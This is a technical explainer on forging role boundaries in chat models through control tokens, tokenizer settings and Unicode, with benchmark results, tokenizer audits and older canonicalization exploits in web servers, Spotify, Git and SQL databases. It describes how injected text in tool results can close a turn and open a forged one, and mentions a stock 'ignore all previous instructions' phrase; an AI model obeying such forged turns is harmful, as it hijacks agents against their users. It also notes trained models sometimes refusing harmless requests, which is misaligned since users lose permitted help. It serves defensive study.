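# Forged role boundaries in chat models: control tokens, Unicode and tokenizer mismatches

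## How a chat becomes one sequence of tokens

A forged role boundary is text inside one message that a chat model treats as the end of that message and the start of another, usually from someone with more authority. This is possible because the model receives text from its developer, its user and the web pages it fetches as one sequence of tokens, the numbered units of text that a language model reads. A few reserved tokens mark who is speaking. Untrusted text can pass for one of these markers if the tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens, turns typed characters into the real marker, or if the model responds to an imitation as if it were real.

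Forged role boundaries can do the most harm in agents, which are chat models that call tools (such as an email search or a browser) and act on the results. Anyone who can send the user an email or edit a web page the agent reads can put text into the model's input.

### From messages to numbers

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has content, which is its text, and a role, which is a label such as system, user, assistant or tool that identifies the message's source and how much authority it has. A language model can't read a list. *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source model library, explains that all language models continue a sequence of tokens, even after they are trained on chats. Every chat model therefore comes with a chat template, a set of formatting rules that turns the list into one string with markers between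 the messages. The rules vary by model. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* illustrates this process with a short conversation. The system message describes a helpful assistant, and the user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model replies with a request to run the function get_current_weather for "Tokyo, JP". It can't run anything itself, so the application runs the function and adds the result (15 degrees, sunny) to the message list. The template then writes out the whole conversation again, and the model continues it with a sentence telling the user the weather.

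The sequence for that conversation starts with a marker for the beginning of the sequence. The system turn follows, with an opening marker, the word "system", the instruction, a description of the weather function inside its own markers, and a closing marker. The user's turn has the same shape. The model's turn holds the function request between one pair of markers, the result between another pair, and finally the answer. Gemma 4 keeps the tool result inside the model's turn, whereas Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives the general convention as appending it in a separate message with the role "tool". Either way, the result is a string from outside the conversation. In the Gemma example, a weather service could replace the word "sunny" with anything, and only two markers separate that word from the model's answer.

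When the model should reply next, many templates end the string with the opening of an assistant turn. Without that opening, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because nothing else marks whose turn it is.

The tokenizer then cuts the string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. Most pieces are subwords, which can be whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. Byte pair encoding, a standard way to build such a vocabulary, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a sample of text. The vocabulary also contains control tokens, which are entries reserved for structure, such as the start of a turn or the end of a tool result. Each control token has a reserved identifier, the number that stands for it in the model's input, and a surface string, the printable spelling that anyone can type. The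 tokenizer described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 201,088 tokens, combining an existing byte-pair vocabulary with extra tokens for the models' chat format.

Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* prints the numbers for about the shortest chat possible, in which a user of GPT-3.5 Turbo has written "Hello" and the assistant is about to reply. There are seven:

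| Identifier | What it stands for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100264 | marker that opens a turn | control token |
| 882 | the word "user" | ordinary token |
| 198 | a line break | ordinary token |
| 9906 | the word "Hello" | ordinary token |
| 100265 | marker that closes a turn | control token |
| 100264 | marker that opens a turn | control token |
| 78191 | the word "assistant" | ordinary token |

Only 9906 came from the user's message, and the template supplied the other numbers. Four of the seven are ordinary tokens, including both role names. If the user types "user" at the start of a line, it also becomes 882. The control token in front of a role word is what makes it a label. Other model families work the same way. *Breaking the Block*, a 2025 paper on interpreting chat models, lists the Qwen numbers for the two role words as 872 and 77091, and for the opening and closing markers as 151644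 and 151645.

A model can therefore safely work out who is speaking by looking back to the most recent control token and reading the role word right after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule, which a two-layer transformer could carry out. But ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn it, because many less reliable rules give the same answers on conversations without forged roles.

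### One marker, two encodings

Ordinary subword segmentation would not turn typed text into a reserved identifier, but a separate table of added tokens can. According to the source code of *fastokens 0.2.0*, a Rust tokenizer library, a tokenizer in the Hugging Face file format first searches the text for the literal strings in this table and assigns each match its identifier. It then normalizes and segments only the text between matches. Under the default settings in Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation*, a match can even fall inside a longer word.

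This design is reasonable for the template, which has to produce control tokens. But as Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) point out in *Nameless Tokenization*, the same function also encodes the message content, which should never produce them. Once the template has pasted everything into one string, nothing in it shows who wrote which characters.

In August 2024, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy criticized tokenizers for parsing control tokens in input, the programmer Simon Willison published a short demonstration, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. Willison (2024) encoded the text of the marker that opens the assistant's turn in Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, in two ways. The default settings produced a single token, 32001. Hugging Face's special-token flag, which encodes such strings as ordinary text, produced six: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. The middle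 two are fragments of the word "assistant" and the others are punctuation, with 29989 appearing twice because the same character stands on both sides of the word.

Both lists decode to the same text, so a person reading the decoded prompt can't tell whether the model received a real marker or a harmless mention of one. The model can distinguish the two because each identifier selects its own learned vector, and in training the vector for 32001 appears where an assistant's turn really begins. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) describes the same situation for Qwen3, whose turn-opening marker can be encoded as either one reserved token or six subwords. The request, the served text and the audit log show identical characters in both cases, so an investigator needs the identifiers to determine which encoding the model received.

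### Typed labels, then ChatML

Roles began as labels that users typed by hand. In the GPT-3 era, around 2020, a model that received "What is 1+1?" might answer "What is 2+2?", because a list of sums was a plausible continuation. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recounts how people got useful answers by writing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The training data contained enough dialogues for the model to fill in the reply. ChatGPT turned these labels into tags that software inserted and users could no longer edit. Developers later added a role for private reasoning and a tool role for function results, which came to carry everything an agent reads from outside. Each addition solved an engineering problem, and nobody designed the roles as a security system, though they now have to serve as one.

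OpenAI noticed the danger early. In 2023 it described Chat Markup Language (ChatML), its format for ChatGPT models, in a file called chatml.md in its openai-python code repository. A copy survives on GitHub, where edwardzjl (2023) posted it as *openai's chat markup language*. The file shows each conversation in two forms. The first is a list in which control tokens are separate objects from the strings of message text, so typed characters can't become a control token by accident. The second is one long string with the markers written among the text. OpenAI labelled this the "unsafe raw string" format and warned that it allows injections from user input, "similar to SQL injections", in which a database runs text from a web form as part of a command.

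In the same file, OpenAI saw an opportunity to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", since ChatML marks the source of each piece of text for the model. For this to work, the marks must be impossible to fake and the model must go by them. The warning about raw strings concerned the first requirement.

In practice the raw string spread anyway. Microsoft's page advises developers to keep users from including control tokens in their input, but its own sample code builds a prompt by joining the markers and the message text into one string, with no check in between. (The GPT-3.5 version that accepted such prompts left standard service in February 2025.)

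### What a role is worth

Forging a role boundary is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model will process, hoping the model will follow them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct injection, where the application's user writes the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text arrives through a web page or a tool. In the paper's example, an email assistant opens the user's latest message, finds an order to forward the entire inbox to a stranger, and obeys it.

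Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI blamed the problem on models having no notion of privilege. They compared the models to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. Their remedy, the instruction hierarchy, ranks messages by source, with the system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. If the instruction conflicts with them, the model should ignore it, or refuse if it has no way to continue.

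To teach this, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on synthetic conversations. When an instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For simplicity, the team treated every instruction embedded in web results as a conflict. Defense against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training) improved by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The training also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss models learned a version with five ranks, in which developer instructions rank between system and user instructions.

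Explicit training of this kind is only part of the cause. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary chat data has the same effect, because the assistant in recorded conversations nearly always follows the system message. The paper concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement, since training has already taught the model to give more influence to text with a privileged label. Most jailbreaks try to make the model disregard the role hierarchy, whereas a forged boundary exploits the hierarchy by misleading the model about who is speaking. The attack works best on a model that follows the hierarchy closely, so better obedience to roles, on its own, can make a convincing forgery more useful to an attacker.

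### What the attacker controls

Most studies of forged boundaries use a threat model in which the attacker chooses the text of one message, or of a document that a search or tool inserts into a message, but can't choose token identifiers. The defender runs the tokenizer. For agents, Zhan and colleagues specify that the attacker writes the bytes of one tool result and can't change the system prompt, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server's configuration. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and tokenizer files, so the attacker also knows the template and all its control tokens, and the defender can't rely on keeping them secret.

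Yang and colleagues turn this into a condition that an engineer can check. Let *E* be the encoder that the server applies to message content, and *C* the set of reserved identifiers that the template uses. The boundary is unforgeable at the level of identifiers if

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t* that the attacker could choose.

A control token's surface string is the simplest *t* that can break the condition, and an audit of 256 deployed chat tokenizers found that it does so on all of them under default settings. Edelman and colleagues, by contrast, describe modern templates as already ensuring that control tokens can never appear inside message content. The format should work that way, and some hosted services do enforce it. For example, Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude sanitizes a reasoning marker that a user types. For downloadable models, the audit is the better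 guide to what a developer gets.

The condition does not cover callers who can submit token identifiers directly. It also does not prevent imitation, because a tokenizer that meets the condition still passes the attacker's characters to the model as ordinary text, and the model may treat them as a real role boundary.

### Two benchmarks

Most measurements on agents come from two test suites, whose scores mean different things. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and gives it the response containing the attacker's instruction. For the 30 instructions that do direct harm, the attack succeeds if the agent's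 next action is the harmful tool call. For the 32 that steal data, the agent has to fetch the data and then send it off, with GPT-4 simulating the tool's reply in between. The headline rate excludes malformed responses, so that an agent isn't counted as safe just because it failed to call a tool correctly. The attacks succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-4 prompted to act as an agent, and 47% of the time when the attacker added a stock phrase about ignoring all previous instructions.

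*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on whole tasks in a simulated office workspace, Slack team, travel agency and bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, which are paired within each environment to give 629 security cases, 240 of them in the workspace. The agent chooses its own tools, making as many as 18 calls in some tasks, and encounters the malicious text as it works. Ordinary code then inspects the environment to check, for instance, whether the money moved. The team avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. They report the share of tasks solved without an attack, the share solved correctly under attack, and the targeted attack success rate, which is the share of cases where the attacker's goal is achieved. The suite has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection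 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations.

An InjecAgent score mostly reflects whether a model immediately follows an injected instruction, while an AgentDojo score also depends on whether the model can complete the attacker's task. In the original AgentDojo tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models failed to complete the task even after the injection had worked.

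A low score can also mislead because a model would refuse some of the malicious tasks no matter who asked. To correct for this, Edelman and colleagues also gave each model AgentDojo's malicious instructions as real user requests. On the workspace tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of them when they arrived in a tool result disguised as a user's message and 28.6% when the user really had asked, so its refusals are not evidence that it resisted the forgery.

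## Canonicalization failures in web servers, accounts and file systems

Typed characters can turn into structure in chat models, and the same problem has existed for decades in web servers, account systems and file systems. It usually comes from a mistake in canonicalization, which means reducing different spellings of the same thing to one agreed form. Software needs this step because the same username can be written BigBird or bigbird, a space in a web address can appear as %20, and a file path can go into a folder and straight back out.

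Typically, a program checks one spelling of a name and a later component acts on another. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates this with a short Java example. The program should open only files in the folder /safe_dir/, so it checks that the requested path starts with that name. The path /safe_dir/../ passes this check, but two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so its canonical form is /, the top of the file system. The corrected program works out the canonical path first and then checks it. The entry also warns against decoding the same input twice, which the catalogue lists separately as CWE-174.

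In general, let *P* be the check, and let *f* be everything that later components do to a text before acting on it. The program tests *P*(*x*), but its safety depends on *P*(*f*(*x*)). An attacker needs a text *x* that passes the check while *f*(*x*) would fail it. In the Java example, *f* resolves the two dots. In real incidents, *f* has been a character decoder, a username normalizer or a file system.

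### Web servers that decoded after the check

A web server should give visitors only the files in its web folders. In 2000, Microsoft's Internet Information Server (IIS) enforced this by resolving every "../" in a requested address and refusing requests that climbed above the top web folder. Graham (2000) explained in a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list that IIS resolved the path before passing it to the operating system. If a visitor asked for /advice/nosuchdirectory/../default.htm, IIS removed "nosuchdirectory/../", had the operating system open /advice/default.htm, and returned that file.

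The function that resolved the path could not decode Unicode, but the operating system could, so an attacker could write the slash in a form that only the operating system recognized. IIS treated the dots and the encoded slash as part of a folder name, as it would with a folder called "..rob..", and left them in place. The operating system then decoded the slash and followed the path out of the web folders.

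An overlong encoding, which uses more bytes than a character needs, disguised the slash. UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, uses one byte for common characters and several for others. The slash is character number 47, which fits in the seven bits of a one-byte character. A two-byte character has eleven bits, so 47 also fits there with four extra zeros in front, and longer forms allow more padding. Only the shortest form is correct, but a decoder that doesn't check for this accepts longer ones too. Graham listed five overlong forms of the slash and found that IIS accepted the two that fit in three bytes or fewer.

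Microsoft (2000) warned that an anonymous visitor could use the flaw to run most operating system commands or upload new programs to the server, though without an administrator's rights. The patch made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid. Microsoft had released it two months earlier for a different canonicalization flaw, so administrators who had installed it were already protected. The Nimda worm later used the same flaw to spread (Microsoft, 2008), so many administrators had evidently not installed the patch.

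In May 2001, Microsoft (2001) disclosed another way for requests to reach files outside the web folders. IIS decoded each request, ran its security checks on the result, and then needlessly decoded it again. CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) describes the encoding, in which a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits stand for a character. A space is %20, and the percent sign itself is %25, so %2520 becomes %20 after one pass and a space after two. An attacker could encode a forbidden character twice in this way, so that it was still a percent code during the checks and became the character only in the second pass.

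Rejecting malformed input would not have helped, because these requests were well formed at every stage. Microsoft fixed the flaw by running the security checks after the last translation step.

Overlong UTF-8 caused another vulnerability in 2008, in Apache Tomcat, a server for Java web applications. *Apache Tomcat UTF8 Directory Traversal Vulnerability* (Taschner, 2008) reported that an attacker could use a malformed request to read any file on the server if the administrator had enabled two settings, one for links and one for UTF-8 addresses. Three weeks later, Thomas (2008) announced for the Tomcat developers that the UTF-8 setting alone was enough to expose the files in an application's own folder.

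*Java Runtime UTF-8 Decoder Smuggling Vector* (Rowe, 2009) explained that Tomcat did check its paths but relied on Java's built-in character decoder, which let overlong sequences through when it should have reported an error. The Java versions from Sun, HP, IBM, Apple and others all had this flaw, ten years after the UTF-8 specification had declared such sequences invalid. Tomcat's developers could not repair Java, so they made Tomcat reject any request whose path changed in decoding, which left the other parts of a request unprotected.

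Rowe was more worried about servers behind a proxy, a separate program that receives requests first and often controls access. Web standards give no special meaning to bytes outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, so a correct proxy passes them on unchanged. If the Java server behind it then decodes those bytes into a slash or a line break, the server carries out a different request from the one the proxy approved, even though the proxy has no bug.

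### A username that changed on the second pass

*Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*, which Spotify published in 2013, describes an incident over an Easter weekend some years earlier. On Good Friday a user wrote on Spotify's support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to prove it, and within minutes the manager's account had a new playlist and a new password.

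Spotify allowed Unicode usernames. To stop people from registering names that looked alike, it also stored a canonical version of each name, in which BigBird and bigbird were the same. In the company's example, an attacker who wants the account bigbird registers the same name in small raised capitals, ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ. The function that computed canonical names turned this into BIGBIRD, and if it ran again on BIGBIRD, it produced bigbird.

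The attack needed only the ordinary steps for resetting a password:

1. At registration the function ran once. BIGBIRD was not in use, so the attacker got the account.
2. When the attacker asked to reset the password, the function again ran once, and Spotify emailed a link to the address registered for BIGBIRD.
3. When the attacker used the link, the function ran on a name that was already canonical. The result was bigbird, so the new password went to the victim's account.

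Spotify had assumed that the function was idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing (*n*(*n*(*x*)) = *n*(*x*) for every name *x*). The specification behind the function guaranteed this only for characters in Unicode 3.2, which did not include the raised capitals. The library Spotify used originally raised an error for characters outside that version, but the error disappeared when an upgrade from Python 2.4 to 2.5 changed a standard module that the library depended on.

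Within hours, Spotify adopted a stopgap that accepted a new name only if it was identical to its canonical form. For the permanent fix, engineers applied the canonicalization function again to its own output and rejected any name that changed on the second pass. They could have checked each character against Unicode 3.2 instead, but the second pass directly tests whether the canonical form is stable, and it would also catch failures with other causes.

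Later standards leave less to the programmer. *RFC 8265* (Saint-Andre and Melnikov, 2017) specifies the order in which software must process a Unicode username. The software first converts wide and narrow characters to their ordinary forms and checks that the name contains only permitted characters. It then changes capitals to lower case, normalizes the characters and applies a rule for right-to-left scripts. Finally, it checks that the name is not empty, since canonicalization can delete everything in it. The software must complete all these steps before treating the name as valid.

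### Characters that became part of a web address

Spotify's function gave incorrect results on characters it was not designed to handle, but normalization can also cause problems when it works as specified. *Host/Split*, a 2019 talk by Birch, a member of Microsoft's Office security team, described a class of attacks on the host name, the part of a web address that identifies the server.

Host names can contain Unicode characters, but the underlying network uses ASCII, so software normalizes the characters and then encodes any that are still outside ASCII. The single character ℀, an old abbreviation for "account of", normalizes to the three ASCII characters "a/c". In a web address, a slash ends the host name. A host name that ended in ".office.com" can therefore end earlier after normalization, at a domain that belongs to the attacker.

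Birch showed how this could defeat OAuth, a common way to sign in to one service through another. The sign-in server checks a return address against a list of permitted ones, then sends a secret code there. Older lists often allowed any host name ending in ".office.com". The server checked the address as written and approved it, but Microsoft's Edge browser then normalized the host name and delivered the code to the attacker's site. Birch also found a way to steal Office sign-in tokens, which failed only because an unrelated bug garbled the character in transit.

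Microsoft's .NET, Python and Java had similar flaws, and all three received patches in 2019. The .NET patch separates the host name from the rest of the address, converts only the host name, and checks that the conversion added no characters with special meaning in an address. A standard option for host name conversion would also have blocked the dangerous characters, but many programs leave it off because it also blocks underscores, which some old internal servers have in their names. When Birch reported the behavior to the maintainers of libidn, a conversion library used on Linux, they replied that it was by design.

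### File names that another computer reads differently

Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, keeps its settings in a folder named .git, along with any hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically. If a project could include its own .git folder, anyone who downloaded the project might end up running the project owner's code. Git therefore refused to store or unpack files in a folder of that name.

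Git compared names exactly, which is correct on Linux, where .git and .Git are two different folders. On Windows and Mac computers they are usually the same folder. HFS+, the Mac file system of the time, also ignored certain invisible Unicode characters, so .git with one of them inserted still led to the same folder. Windows also recognized a shortened name for the folder, a feature left over from older software. In all these cases, Git accepted a name because it didn't match .git, and the file system then wrote into the protected folder.

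Hamano (2014) announced the fix for this flaw, CVE-2014-9390, in the release notes for Git 2.2.1. Git now rejects .git on every system, however it is capitalized. It rejects the Mac and Windows aliases on the systems they affect, and administrators can turn on the same protection elsewhere. Git's consistency checker looks for the aliases on every system, because a Linux server that isn't at risk itself can still pass a dangerous project to a Mac. Hamano urged hosting services to update for that reason.

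Git's developers had to write their own imitation of the file system's rules for interpreting names, which works only as long as it is complete. They could not query the file system directly, as the program in MITRE's example does, because it might be on someone else's computer.

### SQL injection and the limits of escaping

Databases have the closest parallel to a chat template, because applications also build database commands by pasting untrusted text into a string. SQL is the language of those commands. To look up a customer named Smith, an application might send:

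SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. If the customer is called O'Brien, the name appears to end after the O and the command breaks. In SQL injection, an attacker deliberately ends the name early and writes the rest of the text so that the database runs it as part of the command.

For years the usual defense was escaping. The application marks each quotation mark in the visitor's text as an ordinary character, often by putting a backslash before it. This works if the escaping function and the database treat the same bytes as quotation marks and backslashes. That is easy in UTF-8, where the bytes of a multi-byte character are never the same as those of ASCII characters. But in some East Asian encodings, including GBK for Chinese, the byte for a backslash can also be the second half of a two-byte character.

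A user storing file data ran into this by accident, in MySQL's *Bug #8378 String escaped incorrectly with client character set 'gbk'*. The MySQL developer Jim Winstead explained the error in February 2005. The data contained a byte that can begin a GBK character, followed by a quotation mark. The two don't form a valid character, so the escaping function put a backslash between them. But the first byte and the backslash do form a valid character, so the server read them as one and the quotation mark was left unescaped.

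In *addslashes() Versus mysql_real_escape_string()* (2006), Shiflett used this effect to log in to a test application without a valid username or password. The application relied on a simple PHP escaping function that ignored encodings. Shiflett recommended either a function that takes the encoding into account or parameterized queries. A response to that article, *mysql real escape string versus prepared statements*, argued that the encoding-aware function was prone to the same kind of failure. MySQL said in an advisory, which FreeBSD reproduced, that the problem with simple escaping was impossible to fix on the server. The server receives only the finished string, which, like a finished chat prompt, doesn't record who wrote each part.

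Nearly twenty years later, PostgreSQL, another widely used database, needed a fix for a similar fault. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-1094* (2025) rates its severity at 8.1 out of 10. The escaping functions in its client library did not fully check whether their input was validly encoded. This was harmless if the application sent the escaped text straight to the database server, which checks the encoding itself. But some applications passed the text through psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, which handled certain invalid bytes differently. Text that the application had escaped correctly could then break out of its quotation marks.

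The security company Rapid7 found the flaw while studying attacks on BeyondTrust Remote Support, a product for controlling computers remotely. In every scenario Rapid7 tested, an attacker needed the PostgreSQL flaw to run code on the target. SecurityWeek connected those attacks to compromised machines at the US Treasury.

The repaired functions report an error when they find invalid text. Some older ones cannot report errors, so they alter their output so that the server is certain to reject it. According to PostgreSQL's *Release 17.3* (2025), the fix works only if the escaping function, the server and everything between them agree on the encoding. That condition was not met in the GBK case. A week after releasing the fix, the developers corrected what PostgreSQL's *Release 14.17* (2025) calls a "serious oversight" in it, which had made two functions read past the length the application specified.

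Parameterized queries, also called prepared statements, remove the need for escaping. The application sends the command with a placeholder where the value belongs:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?

The database works out the structure of this command, and the application supplies the name separately. The database never searches the name for quotation marks, so O'Brien needs no escaping, and no choice of bytes or encoding can turn a name into a command. Parameterized queries stopped SQL injection through values supplied this way.

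SQL injection continued in applications that still assembled commands from strings, and some did so without their developers' knowledge. Some database libraries only emulate parameterized queries, by escaping the values and inserting them into the command themselves. The programming tutorial site Baeldung recommends turning this emulation off in PHP. Placeholders can also stand only for values, so if visitors can choose which column to sort by, the application has to build that part of the command another way, preferably by picking the column from a fixed list.

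### Six rules

Each of these incidents supports a rule for handling untrusted text.

1. Decode once. IIS broke this rule in 2001. Running a decoder again to be safe is a mistake, because text may legitimately contain something that looks like a code. A file whose name really is "%20" has the address %2520, and a second pass would turn its name into a space.

2. Reject malformed input. This would have stopped the overlong slashes in IIS and Tomcat. Repairing the input is harder to get right. PostgreSQL's 2025 fix at first removed some valid bytes that followed an invalid one. The next day Misch, in *Decision by Monday*, asked the other developers whether to remove fewer bytes. One of them, Jeff Davis, answered that the next byte might be an important delimiter, and that deleting it could cause a security problem elsewhere in the application. They changed the fix so that it replaced only the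 first byte.

3. Canonicalize before checking. In the HostSplit attack, the sign-in server approved a host name that the browser had yet to normalize. Birch recommends making every security decision on the final ASCII form of the name.

4. Use a canonicalizer that is stable when repeated. Spotify's was not, for characters outside Unicode 3.2. Programmers can test this on every input as it arrives, at the cost of one extra pass, and don't have to trust a specification or a library to guarantee it.

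5. Let the check and the consumer share one parser, where the consumer is whatever finally acts on the text. Graham argued in 2000 that a program must interpret a path exactly as the file system does, and suspected that violations of this rule explained a good share of all known path attacks. The Git flaw violated it, and so did one in Varnish, a cache that answers requests on behalf of a web server. According to Varnish Software's *HTTP/1 absolute URL parsing deficiency* (2026), some versions could pass a full web address, where a path belonged, to a server that accepted either. An attacker might then have bypassed a login or planted false content in the cache. GCVE's *CVE-2026-34475* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-180, the same weakness as in MITRE's Java example. When two programs can't share a parser, the safest course is to refuse anything they might read differently. Varnish Software's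 workaround does this by rejecting almost every request that doesn't begin with a slash.

6. Carry structure outside the data. Escaping protects a boundary written in the same characters as the text it encloses, so it fails whenever two programs disagree about those characters. A parameterized query has no such boundary to forge. OpenAI's list form of ChatML, which keeps control tokens apart from the strings of message text, follows the same principle.

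## Control tokens written in message text

Most software for open-weight chat models joins the template's markers and the message text into one string and encodes them together, unlike a parameterized query, which keeps commands and data separate. An attacker can therefore forge a boundary by writing the marker's published spelling in a message, without using malformed characters or double encoding.

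Tokenizing message text separately from role markers would prevent this. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, describes a process that does so, which turns any control string inside a message into ordinary text. Downloadable models rarely work this way by default, and two research groups have counted how many are exposed.

### The audit of 256 tokenizers

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published an audit of chat tokenizers. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public model hub, where a repository holds a model's parameters, tokenizer and chat template. They dropped 120 repositories that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running code from the repository, which left 256.

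To find which control tokens each model uses, the team ran its template on sample conversations and recorded the reserved identifiers in the output. Searching the template's source code is unreliable because some templates assemble a marker from pieces. The researchers then typed each control token's surface string into a user message and checked whether its identifier appeared in the model's input.

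The tests covered each string alone, inside a sentence, with padding, repeated, between line breaks and in several Unicode variants. Each input went to the tokenizer directly and again through the function that renders the chat template, and every test was then repeated with the special-token flag on. A tokenizer counted as forgeable if any string produced any of the identifiers.

All 256 tokenizers were forgeable under their default settings. With the flag on, 145 of them still were.

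| Model family | Tokenizers | Forgeable by default | Forgeable with the flag on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 100% | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 100% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 100% | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 100% | 50.0% |
| AllenAI | 4 | 100% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| Other | 132 | 100% | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 100% | 56.6% |

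Qwen accounts for 50 of the 145 tokenizers that remained forgeable, about a third. The flag worked on all 16 tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Some of the other percentages are based on very few tokenizers. AllenAI's 25%, for example, is one out of four.

The audit tested tokenizers, not finished applications, which may clean message text before tokenizing it. It also counted a tokenizer as forgeable if an attacker could produce even one marker, though some markers are more useful than others. A tokenizer that converts only a reasoning marker therefore gets the same result in the table as one that lets a user open a system turn.

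### Why the flag misses tool markers

The split_special_tokens flag splits only the tokens that the model's developer marked as special. In a Hugging Face tokenizer file, each entry in the table of added tokens has a setting that marks it as special or not. Even with the flag on, the tokenizer still converts the surface string of an entry not marked as special into its token.

In the audit, 56.2% of the models had at least one control token that their developers had not declared special, close to the share that remained forgeable with the flag on. These tokens were most often the markers that open and close tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B has eight control tokens by the audit's definition, and the flag misses six of them. It covers all 13 in Gemma 4 31B, all 12 in Ministral 3 8B, all seven in gpt-oss-20b and all four in Llama 3.1 8B.

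Developers probably left tool markers off the list of special tokens to keep them visible in the model's output. In Hugging Face's library, the setting that makes a token special also controls whether software removes it when converting the output back into text. Applications usually remove the end-of-turn marker, but they need the markers around a tool call to find the call and run it. Declaring those markers special would help protect the input but could break the code that reads the output.

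A developer can easily miss the gap because, as Zhan and colleagues point out, the flag leaves these tokens whole without raising an error. Someone who tests it on Qwen3's turn-opening marker will see six harmless subwords and may conclude that the flag always works. Zhan and colleagues also describe a tempting workaround, which is to bypass the table of added tokens by calling the subword segmenter directly. This also skips some necessary text preparation, so leading spaces and some accents disappear, and an emoji produces no tokens at all. The result still looks correct on the plain control strings a developer would probably test.

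The gap affects agents most, because they read text from strangers in tool results. With the flag on, an attacker who controls a web page can't open a system turn in Qwen3 by typing its markers, but can close the tool result that contains the page and open a second, forged one. Zhan and colleagues built such blocks entirely from tool markers that the flag misses. On all four models they tested this way, the blocks worked better with their reserved identifiers than without them.

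### A second count

Zhan and colleagues also ran their own survey of popular tokenizers. They took the 400 most-downloaded text-generation models on the Hugging Face Hub that had a chat template and loaded without custom code. Many of these models are modified versions of others and use the same tokenizer, so the researchers grouped together those whose tokenizers behaved identically. This left 67 distinct configurations.

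For each model, the researchers encoded the surface string of every added token with and without the flag. If both encodings gave the same single token ID, the flag had no effect on that token. They then sorted these unaffected tokens by function, because model families spell the same marker differently, and looked for the ones that mark tool calls, tool results or reasoning.

They also checked that an attacker could put each token into a real prompt. A token counted only if its identifier appeared when its string was in a message and was absent otherwise. This excluded any token that the template adds anyway, although an extra copy of such a token inside a tool result could still create a false boundary, so the census is a lower bound.

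In 33 of the 67 configurations, the flag missed at least one such token, with a median of four and a maximum of 19. These configurations covered 255 of the 400 models (64%). In four models, the flag also missed a role marker. Before the reachability check, the flag missed 13 tool or reasoning tokens in DeepSeek-V3.1, ten in GLM-4.5, and six each in Qwen3 and Seed-OSS-36B. It missed none in Llama 3.1 or gpt-oss, which agrees with the audit.

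The flag failed for 57% of models in the audit, and for 64% of models and 49% of configurations in the census. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two studies chose models and counted tokens differently. Yang and colleagues stopped at the 400th repository and discarded the unusable ones, whereas Zhan and colleagues continued until they had 400 usable models, so their sample extends further down the popularity list. The audit counted any control token that the template produced in the sample conversations. The census counted only tool and reasoning tokens, and only if they were absent from the prompt until an attacker typed them.

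The two shares in the census differ because configurations with a gap are copied more often, each covering nearly eight models on average, compared with about four for each of the others. The share of models is the better guide to how likely a popular download is to have the problem, while the share of configurations is closer to how often developers have made the choice that causes it, since it counts a tokenizer once however many models reuse it. Both studies left out models that need custom tokenizer code.

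### Advice since 2023

Hugging Face added the flag to its Transformers library in August 2023, in version 4.32.0. A year later, Willison wrote that the problem had confused him for most of a year before he learned of the flag from Karpathy.

In the full post from which Willison quoted, Karpathy showed that Llama 3's tokenizer, by default, converted the model's end-of-text marker in a string to control token 128001 and added a beginning-of-text token, 128000, at the front. He recommended turning off both behaviors, the first with the special-token flag and the second with a separate option, and then adding control tokens in the application's own code. Developers should also check the tokens their programs produce, since Karpathy expected about half of existing code to have related bugs.

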